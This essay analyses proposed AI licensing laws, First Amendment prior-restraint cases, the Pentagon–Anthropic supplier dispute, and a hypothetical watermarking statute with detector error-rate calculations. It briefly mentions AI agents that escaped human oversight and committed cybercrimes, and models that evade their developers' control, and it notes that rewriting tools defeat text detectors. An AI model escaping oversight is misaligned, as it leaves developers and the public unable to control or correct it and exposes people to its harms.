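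The July bill also contained an identity condition. The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* describes a public register of large developers and a duty to disclose who ultimately owns them. The testing organisations would themselves need licences, and the Commerce Secretary could order a developer to suspend or restrict a model, even one used only internally, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. The revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards, so much would depend on how the Secretary interprets "dangerous".

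The SAFE AI Act would require models to meet government standards before a company used them internally or released them. The regulator could also limit how fast a company's models gain new capabilities. Emergency powers would begin almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider that delay the draft's biggest problem, given how quickly AI is advancing. But the delay may help applicants worried about censorship, because officials can publish their standards before they start refusing models.

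*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) promises "due process" and limits the emergency power to "serious and immediate danger", but doesn't specify an appeal court or a deadline for a ruling. A company could probably sue anyway, since federal law generally lets courts review an agency's final decision and overturn it if it is arbitrary. Such a case can take months or years, and the company would have to bring it while its model stayed off the market.

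### How narrowly to define danger

Anthropic circulated its own draft to lawmakers, with a much narrower power to block models. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could act only against a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. The government therefore could not block a chatbot because its gloomy economic forecasts might cause a billion-dollar fall in share prices.

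This list protects opinions well, but critics think it does too little to protect the public. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft might make dangerous models harder to stop than they are now, and that it reads like a victory for the company's business interests. Anthropic would certainly benefit from limits on the government's power over its products, but that does not determine whether the list is too short. A legislature could lengthen it without adding an undefined term such as "harm to society".

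An older proposal, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (AGORA, 2025), shows how a broad purpose can blur the line. It begins with risks to national security and public safety but also names economic competitiveness, civil liberties and healthy labour markets. These are reasonable subjects for a study, but as conditions for permission they would be much harder to apply without political judgement, because people disagree about what a healthy labour market is.

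Timing also involves a choice between safety and freedom. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a framework with a compulsory government test before release. The testers could not block a model, and if they missed their deadline, the developer could release it. An understaffed regulator would therefore let dangerous models through. Under the MONITOR Act's approach, an understaffed regulator would hold back harmless models, and an official could suppress a model by not answering the application.

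### Prior restraint in American courts

The Supreme Court set out its modern objection to prior restraint in *Near v. Minnesota* (1931). A Minnesota law let judges close a "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper as a public nuisance. A county prosecutor used it against the *Saturday Press*, an antisemitic paper that accused Minneapolis officials of protecting gangsters. The publisher could resume only if the paper avoided such material. The Court struck the law down by five votes to four, holding that officials who believed the paper had libelled them could sue afterwards. It allowed exceptions, such as blocking publication of the sailing dates of troopships in wartime.

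Those exceptions can extend to technical information. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily barred the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after another publication printed similar material. This reasoning applies better to a model that could guide somebody through building a weapon than to one that criticises a mayor, but the case also shows how quickly a ban can become pointless once the information is available elsewhere.

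*Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) dealt with a standing system of permits. Ronald Freedman showed a film in Baltimore without first sending it to the state's censors, who admitted that they would have approved it. The Court overturned his conviction and required three safeguards for film censorship:

- the censor, not the exhibitor, must go to court and prove that the film is unprotected;
- any ban before the court rules must be brief;
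- the court must reach a final decision promptly.

A content-neutral permit rule needs fewer procedural safeguards. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), campaigners for legal marijuana challenged a rule that required permits for park events of more than 50 people. The Court unanimously upheld it. The rule listed 13 grounds for refusal, such as previous damage to the park, and none depended on the message. Officials had to decide within 28 days and explain any refusal. The campaigners could appeal within the Park District and then go to court, but the District did not have to start the court case itself.

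Registration rules and marking tests for models resemble the park permit more than film censorship, provided that the grounds for refusal are fixed. The objection in Near applies to a test of opinions, and Freedman's safeguards would not save a test meant to exclude lawful views. A safety test is harder to classify because it examines a model's answers, as a film censor examined films, but many of the harms in question come from what people or agents do with the model. It would be easiest to defend in court if it were limited to a short list of such harms and came with a quick hearing.

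Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, are more confident that courts would uphold an approval requirement. They distinguish a "classic" prior restraint, such as a ban on publishing research, from an "administrative" one, such as a licensing procedure for models. They think a classic restraint requires proof of a direct, immediate and irreparable threat, but that courts would probably permit an administrative one. Both favour restricting dangerous AI, and Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has called for a halt to the development of superintelligence. Their distinction is useful for a safety licence, but it would not make a political examination lawful just because an agency used forms and deadlines to conduct it.

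### Are models or their outputs speech?

Prior-restraint doctrine protects speech, so governments may argue that a model is a machine and needs no such protection. American courts have not settled the question. Mark and Scher expect the answer to differ among three parts of a system.

They think the algorithms are probably protected, because researchers use them to explain ideas to one another. Their main precedent is Daniel Bernstein's lawsuit, begun in the 1990s, over an encryption program called Snuffle. The government treated the program as a munition and required a licence to publish it abroad. A trial judge held that its source code was speech, and an appeals panel agreed in 1999. The appeals court then withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a final ruling, so the panel's decision is not binding precedent.

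They think model weights are probably not protected as speech. Weights are the billions of numbers a model learns in training, and no person can read them as a statement. A company that releases them can reply that a vinyl record is also unreadable without a player, yet banning one for its lyrics would restrict speech. The comparison is imperfect because a record contains one performance, while weights can produce texts nobody at the company has imagined.

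Outputs are the most important of the three for the farmers' union. Mark and Scher think courts will protect text that a person creates with a model, but won't treat the model as a speaker with its own rights. The law professors Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued in 2023 that AI output deserves protection largely because of the people who read it and build on it. Law professor Peter Salib replied in 2024 that the output is not protected speech, because no human has decided to communicate its content. He also argued that treating it as speech would make dangerous systems too hard to regulate.

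In an early ruling in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined in May 2025 to treat a chatbot's output as speech. The judge did let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech. The ruling did not settle whether a chatbot's output is speech, and a claim that a chatbot contributed to a death is very different from a claim that it criticised a council.

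Even if neither the weights nor the output counts as the company's speech, users still have rights. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the large quantities of paper and ink that big newspapers used. Paper and ink are not speech, but the state had singled out the tools of publishing. A council that licensed only chatbots that would praise the harvest plan would interfere more directly with residents' writing, since the ink tax did not depend on what the newspapers printed.

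### A safe product or a permit to publish

Supporters of licensing compare AI to aircraft and medicines. A company has to show that a drug is reasonably safe before selling it, because a lawsuit cannot undo a patient's death. Mark and Scher add nuclear power stations, which need one permit for construction and another for operation. The argument for licensing AI is most persuasive where harm would be severe and hard to reverse. For example, if a company publishes the weights of a model that can help design a pathogen, nobody can recall every copy.

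Companies also have a commercial reason to test too little. In a letter to the Senate, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and organisations including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen ask for binding standards and compulsory independent audits. They argue that voluntary transparency reveals only what companies choose to disclose. They refer to AI agents that escaped human oversight and committed cybercrimes, which are product failures much like faulty brakes.

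Opponents answer that models, unlike brakes, produce speech. A drug regulator can apply one safety standard to every patient, but a general-purpose chatbot answers questions about elections, religion and the regulator itself. A regulator that can refuse a model because of one answer can influence all its other answers, as the licensers under the 1662 Act could influence authors whose books they never rejected.

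There is also the practical objection that if approval is expensive, a few large companies will have most of the approved models, and officials will need to influence only those few. The Stationers gained from a similar arrangement. Size thresholds, such as those in the FRONTIER Act, spare small developers this cost, but people who want the best available writing tool will still depend on large developers.

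Each argument is convincing for a different kind of test. Testing whether a model helps an attacker disable a power grid can be compatible with robust political debate, and a grid failure would itself keep many people from communicating. The product-safety argument does not extend to tests for "misinformation" or "social stability", because an official has to decide which disputed claims are dangerous. Persuasion falls between these two and is the hardest case. A model's ability to manipulate people on a large scale would be a real safety concern, but a tester could not measure it without choosing subjects, and a law that blocked unusually persuasive models might remove a good tool for ordinary argument.

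### Discretion over suppliers

A government can influence models through its purchases, without a licensing law. On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Models should be "truth-seeking", which means being accurate and acknowledging uncertainty, and "ideologically neutral", which means not favouring dogmas "such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

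The order's examples of the problem it addresses include an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures such as popes and America's founders. An agency that wants accurate historical pictures has good reason to reject such a product. The order also states that the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market. It lets developers build in ideological judgements if the user asks for them or can readily see them, so a supplier can partly comply by disclosing its instructions to the model. The White House budget office's December 2025 guidance relies heavily on documents such as acceptable-use policies and summaries of how a model works.

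These limits make the order much narrower than China's filing system. A company can refuse the terms and still sell its model to everyone else. But the order names only one side's ideas as its example of bias, which makes it viewpoint control over what agencies buy. If a company sells the same model to agencies and the public, changes made for a federal contract will also reach private users.

American law gives the government considerable freedom to choose what it buys, but does not let it use contracts as a punishment. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Supreme Court held that officials normally may not end a contractor's work in retaliation for criticism. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), it held that the government could not make groups adopt its opposition to prostitution as a condition of a grant. An agency may therefore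 reject a model because it performs badly, but would have a weaker case for rejecting one because the company's founder had opposed the president.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic tests that distinction. Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any such restriction and designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. This went further than declining to buy Claude, because such a designation also discourages or prevents military contractors from using the product in their government work.

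The government argued that Anthropic's continuing ability to influence its models was a security risk, since a supplier might change or limit a system soldiers depended on. Officials also argued that the law, not a company's policy, should determine how the military uses its tools. The first reason is serious because an army has to know that its equipment will work during an operation, and the second because voters can remove a government but not a company's board.

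In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other 2–1, accepting the argument about influence over the models. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, according to The Next Web. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported that the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

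The rulings concern separate designations under separate laws, so they do not simply cancel each other out. The California decision supports the claim that officials can use their discretion over suppliers to punish a viewpoint even without a licensing statute, because the court found that the government had punished a company for what it said. The appeals decision shows that such a claim is harder to prove when officials can offer a plausible security reason. The Supreme Court worried about this same difficulty in the Lakewood case, though the law there gave the mayor hardly any standards to follow.

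The dispute is weaker evidence about what Claude says to the public. Anthropic wanted to restrict how the military used its product, and the designation did not require it to change any political answer. The more likely effect is on Anthropic's competitors, which may now hesitate to criticise a government customer or limit how that customer uses their models.

Informal pressure can reach further than a contract. Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act's approval requirement in effect formalises the Trump administration's existing approach to new models, and report that the SI Force, a White House body, has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. An audit requirement is not a test of opinions, but if an administration can delay a release without a statute, a company may have no published grounds against which to check a refusal and no formal decision to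 challenge. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing someone else's speech. A developer could rely on that case if an official demanded different political answers from its model, but it would have to prove the demand and be willing to sue a government whose cooperation it needed for its next model.

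## Testing a draft law clause by clause

A statute can combine clauses that are harmless alone but dangerous together. Suppose the government of the country that includes the farming district proposes this Synthetic Text Act:

1. A provider must put a machine-readable mark in all text that its AI system generates.
2. Anyone who publishes AI-generated text on public affairs must label it, unless a person has reviewed it and accepts responsibility for it.
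3. Every mark must contain the number of the account that requested the text.
4. Nobody may offer an AI model to the public until the ministry has registered it.
5. The ministry may withdraw registration from a model whose output is harmful to public order.
6. A platform must remove AI-generated text that carries no mark within three hours of its posting.
7. Only the ministry may hold or use a detector for the marks.

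The six questions apply to different clauses. Clauses 1 and 3 determine what the mark records, and clauses 1 and 2 determine which outputs need a mark or a label. Clause 6 sets a consequence and depends on how much a detector can prove. Clauses 3 and 7 determine whom the mark identifies and who can read it. Clauses 4 and 5 concern permission.

| Clause | On its face | In operation | Subject or viewpoint? | What would change the verdict |
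|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Marking | Provenance control | Provenance control, though short texts escape it | Neither | Providers mark some topics and not others |
| 2. Labelling | Provenance and content control | The same, with most of the burden on small publishers | Subject | Officials judge a review by its conclusions |
| 3. Account number | Provenance control | A way to find authors | Viewpoint, if officials trace only critics | Only a court can link a number to a person |
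| 4. Registration | Provenance control | A permit at the ministry's discretion | Viewpoint, if the ministry delays models it dislikes | The statute lists the grounds for refusal and sets a deadline |
| 5. Withdrawal | Content control | Viewpoint control | Viewpoint | The statute lists specific harms and a court applies them |
| 6. Removal | Provenance control | Removal of writing that looks artificial | Neither by design, but some groups lose more posts | Software can reliably find unmarked AI text |
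| 7. Sole detector | Control of evidence | The ministry's word decides every case | Viewpoint, if the ministry tests only critics | Outsiders can repeat the test |

### Marks and labels

Clause 1 is the least troubling, because it covers a leaflet for the harvest plan and a leaflet against it equally. Its weakness is the word "all", because a watermark often cannot work reliably in short text. The European Commission's Code of Practice exempts text under 200 tokens for this reason. If a resident uses a chatbot to write a 60-word post, the provider may do everything possible and still leave no readable mark. Clause 6 would then require the platform to delete the post.

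The clause also does not define "generates". Stan (2026) points out in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* that Claude's watermark can appear in text that the model only proofread. Mike Masnick of Techdirt expects such marking to burden mostly people who use AI properly. Under clause 1 alone that burden is small, since readers cannot see the mark. It grows as other clauses attach consequences to the mark.

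Clause 2 selects text by subject, but it imposes the same duty on supporters and opponents of the plan. That duty is a heavier burden for some publishers than for others. The R Street Institute argues that New York's proposed label for AI-generated news would burden the smallest outlets most, because they have the fewest people to review copy.

Clause 2 also has no exception for satire. The New York Sun's *Babylon Bee Sues New Mexico Over Law Requiring Disclosures on AI-Generated Satire* reports on a lawsuit in which a satirical website argues that a compulsory label "spoils the joke" and violates its right to political speech. Clause 2 is milder than an unavoidable label, because a satirist could avoid labelling the text by reviewing it. But, as with the EU's review exemption, officials who disliked the joke might call the review a sham. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) explains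 that the EU's Code asks publishers to describe how they organise reviews but does not require a record of each one. This saves a small publisher paperwork but leaves it with little proof if an official challenges a particular review.

### Account numbers and the ministry's detector

Clause 3 does not mention opinions, but the ministry chooses which leaflets to test, and it has more reason to trace those that criticize the harvest plan than those that praise it. If it can also demand customer records from the provider, it can identify a critic who is anonymous to other readers. The EU's Code takes the opposite approach for signed metadata, encouraging providers to add details about the AI system while leaving out privacy-sensitive information.

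Clause 7 makes this worse because nobody outside the ministry can check the result. If the ministry announces that a leaflet carries a certain account number, neither the account holder nor a journalist nor a judge's expert can repeat the test. Even the provider could not lawfully test whether its own mark worked. There is a real danger that forgers would practise against the detector, and a government might defend the monopoly as a way to stop them, but the ministry could be mistaken or lying, and the clause gives a court no means of finding out.

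Under the EU's Code, by contrast, anyone with access to a provider's detector can download a digitally signed result containing a hash of the text they submitted and the time of the check. A person accused under clause 3 could use such a result in court to show exactly which text someone had tested and when.

### Registration and public order

Clause 4 resembles a company register, but it doesn't state the grounds for refusing an application or set a deadline for deciding on one. The ministry can therefore keep a model off the market by not acting on its application. The clause could also make it unlawful to offer any open model, because people who run one at home control the software that adds the mark, and the ministry could choose to register only models whose users cannot switch the mark off.

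Clause 5 threatens the expression of opinion more than any other part of the statute. A general-purpose chatbot can write almost anything, so a determined opponent of the company could get it to write a call to riot and send the text to the ministry. The ministry could then withdraw the model or overlook the incident, depending on how the company had behaved. Clause 5 contains no test that a company could pass, whereas even China's filing system publishes pass marks for its political tests.

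The ministry may never need to use the power, because a cautious provider would train its chatbot to avoid criticising the harvest plan. A government worried about real violence could instead list specific harms, such as practical help with an attack, and let a court decide whether the model had caused one. Such a law would still control content, but it would not depend on the ministry's opinion of the protest.

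### A thousand lawful posts a day

Clause 6 requires platforms to find AI text that carries no mark. A watermark detector cannot do this, because such text matches the secret key no better than human writing does. Clause 7 would stop platforms from using the detector anyway. They would have to use software that guesses from style whether AI wrote the text.

Clause 6 would make this method, which the EU's Code calls forensic detection, the basis for deleting people's posts. In June 2026, the Code's drafters judged that the method was not mature enough to meet the AI Act's quality requirements and made it optional.

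Suppose a platform receives 100,000 human-written posts a day, and its software wrongly flags 1% of them as AI-written. It will remove about 1,000 lawful human posts a day, or 365,000 a year. Suppose it also receives 10,000 AI-written posts, of which 9,000 carry a mark. If the software catches 72% of AI text, the day's removals look like this:

| Posts | Received | Removed | Does clause 6 require removal? |
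|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 100,000 | 1,000 | No |
| AI-written and marked | 9,000 | 6,480 | No |
| AI-written and unmarked | 1,000 | 720 | Yes |

Only 720 of the 8,200 removals, about 9%, are posts that the clause covers. Most of the others are posts by people whose provider obeyed clause 1, and they are removed because software that classifies posts by style cannot detect the watermark. With a perfect watermark detector, the platform could keep the 6,480 marked posts, but it would still delete the 1,000 human-written posts.

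The error rate could easily be higher. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran two open detectors on 1.3 million English web pages from before 2022, when capable language models were not yet in use. The detectors wrongly flagged 4.5% and 3.0% of the pages as AI-generated. At those rates, the platform would remove 4,500 or 3,000 human posts a day. On a separate benchmark, each detector caught about 72% of fully AI-generated text.

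Web pages are also longer than most posts. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, calculate that a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of long human texts can wrongly flag about 12% of human texts a quarter as long. At that rate, the platform would wrongly flag about 12,200 human posts a day.

Shorter texts do not raise the false positive rate of every detector. Janga and Zhan set thresholds for a 5% false positive rate at 200 tokens, then tested them on 50-token texts. The rate rose to 16.7% for a detector called Binoculars but fell to 3.5% for one whose average score for human writing also fell on the shorter texts. They recommend against basing a decision about an individual on a short-text detector alone.

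Some commercial detectors do much better. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that GPTZero and Pangram very rarely gave an "AI" verdict on essays written before ChatGPT. Counting "mixed" and low-confidence verdicts as well raised GPTZero's error rate on these essays roughly tenfold. A platform that faced a penalty for every AI post it missed might well count those verdicts, so clause 6 could lead it to flag many more human-written posts as AI.

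*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested the same two products on research abstracts that an AI had lightly edited. GPTZero flagged 38% to 49% of them and Pangram 64% to 80%. Whether these are errors depends on whether a writer who asks for help with grammar has produced "AI-generated text", a term the draft does not define. In the same study, rewriting tools designed to evade detection worked on more than 96% of AI rewrites. An organised propaganda group would probably use such a tool, unlike a resident who wanted help with spelling.

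Some honest writers would lose far more posts than others. *Style as a Confound* (2026) found that false positive rates on the same human-written academic texts ranged from under 1% to nearly 100%, depending on the detector. A platform may have only poor detectors for less widely supported languages. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) reports that one public detector flagged 81.4% of human-written passages in Kazakh.

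In an older test, described in *Who Wrote This?* (2026), seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of English essays by non-native speakers as AI-written. The average fell to 11.6% after the essays received AI assistance. Clause 6 could therefore encourage people to use a chatbot so that their own writing looks human. If the harvest plan's opponents include many migrant farm workers, the clause could also remove more criticism than praise without any official reading the posts.

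The three-hour deadline leaves no time to correct these mistakes before removal. Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* explains that India's three-hour limit applies to flagged unlawful content. Clause 6 starts the clock at posting and covers content that breaks no other law. Appeals would also be hard to win because many writers would have no drafts to show reviewers. If a reviewer spent ten minutes on each of 1,000 complaints, the platform would need about 21 full-time reviewers.

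### A redraft that still informs readers

The government can keep the mark and the label without the powers that threaten speech. A revised Act might read:

1. A provider must mark generated text of at least 200 tokens, whatever its subject. Corrections to a person's own text need no mark.
2. An organisation that publishes AI-generated text of that length without human review must label it, whatever its subject.
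3. No mark or key may identify a user or an account.
4. The ministry must register any provider that gives its name and address and shows that its mark works on sample text. If the ministry does not decide within 28 days, registration is automatic.
5. The ministry may act only against missing marks, missing labels or false registration details. It must allow 30 days for correction before it imposes a fine or withdraws registration.
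6. An independent tribunal hears appeals within 60 days, and penalties wait for its decision. A platform need not remove text merely because it lacks a mark.
7. Providers must let anyone test a text free of charge, within reasonable limits on use. The result must state the detector's error rates for texts of that length.
8. The ministry must publish its enforcement figures every quarter, with separate totals for each ground and for corrections, penalties and successful appeals.

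In clause 4, "works" needs to be defined by a published test that has a fixed passing score and doesn't depend on what the sample text says. An open model could pass with its mark switched on, even though a user might later remove the mark.

### What the changes cost

Because the redraft requires labels regardless of subject, the farmers' union has to label an unreviewed recipe for barley soup. Readers will see more labels and may pay less attention to each, and inspectors will have more harmless text to cover. But no official decides what counts as public affairs. The redraft is still open to the objection that a compulsory label is compelled speech, although a publisher can avoid the label by reviewing the text.

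Removing the account number reduces traceability the most. Investigators will have to rely on other evidence, such as payment records, and some cases will go unsolved. Most of these cases will involve careless offenders, since careful ones could have damaged the number by paraphrasing the text.

Under closed registration criteria, the ministry cannot refuse a model that marks its text perfectly but gives real help with a biological weapon. The country would need a separate safety law with its own list of harms and its own tests. Automatic registration also means a slow ministry will let some weak applications through.

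The 30-day correction period weakens deterrence because a provider can ignore the marking duty until it receives a notice. A company that generated a million long texts a day could produce 30 million unmarked ones before it risked a fine, and an appeal could add another 60 days. The government could limit this by allowing an immediate fine for a second breach within two years. Correction is usually enough for honest mistakes. The EU's Code likewise has signatories review substantiated reports of wrong labels and fix breaches "without undue delay".

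Dropping the removal duty would save the 1,000 human posts and the 6,480 marked ones, but it would also leave all 1,000 unmarked AI posts online. Some of these may be fraudulent or defamatory, and they would stay up until someone showed that they break another law. People who strip out marks would also face less risk. Dropping the duty is probably still the better choice, since the original clause deleted more than ten lawful posts for every post it was meant to catch.

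Wider access to detection helps forgers and people who want to remove a mark, though the limits on use would slow them. The EU's Code lets providers restrict text detection to verified experts for now, partly because an unreliable result could mislead the public. That concern is reasonable, because residents might use the detector to accuse their neighbours. Stating the error rates should help, though some people will ignore them. Free checks are also expensive for small providers, and the Code lets those with fewer than a million monthly users charge heavy users a reasonable fee if detection is costly.

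Publishing the figures has few drawbacks, although it shows evaders which breaches the ministry seldom pursues. The totals would show how many penalties were for a missing label alone, but not whether the ministry had punished only opponents of the harvest plan. To find that out, researchers would also need to compare a sample of the penalised texts with similar unlabelled texts that the ministry had not penalised.
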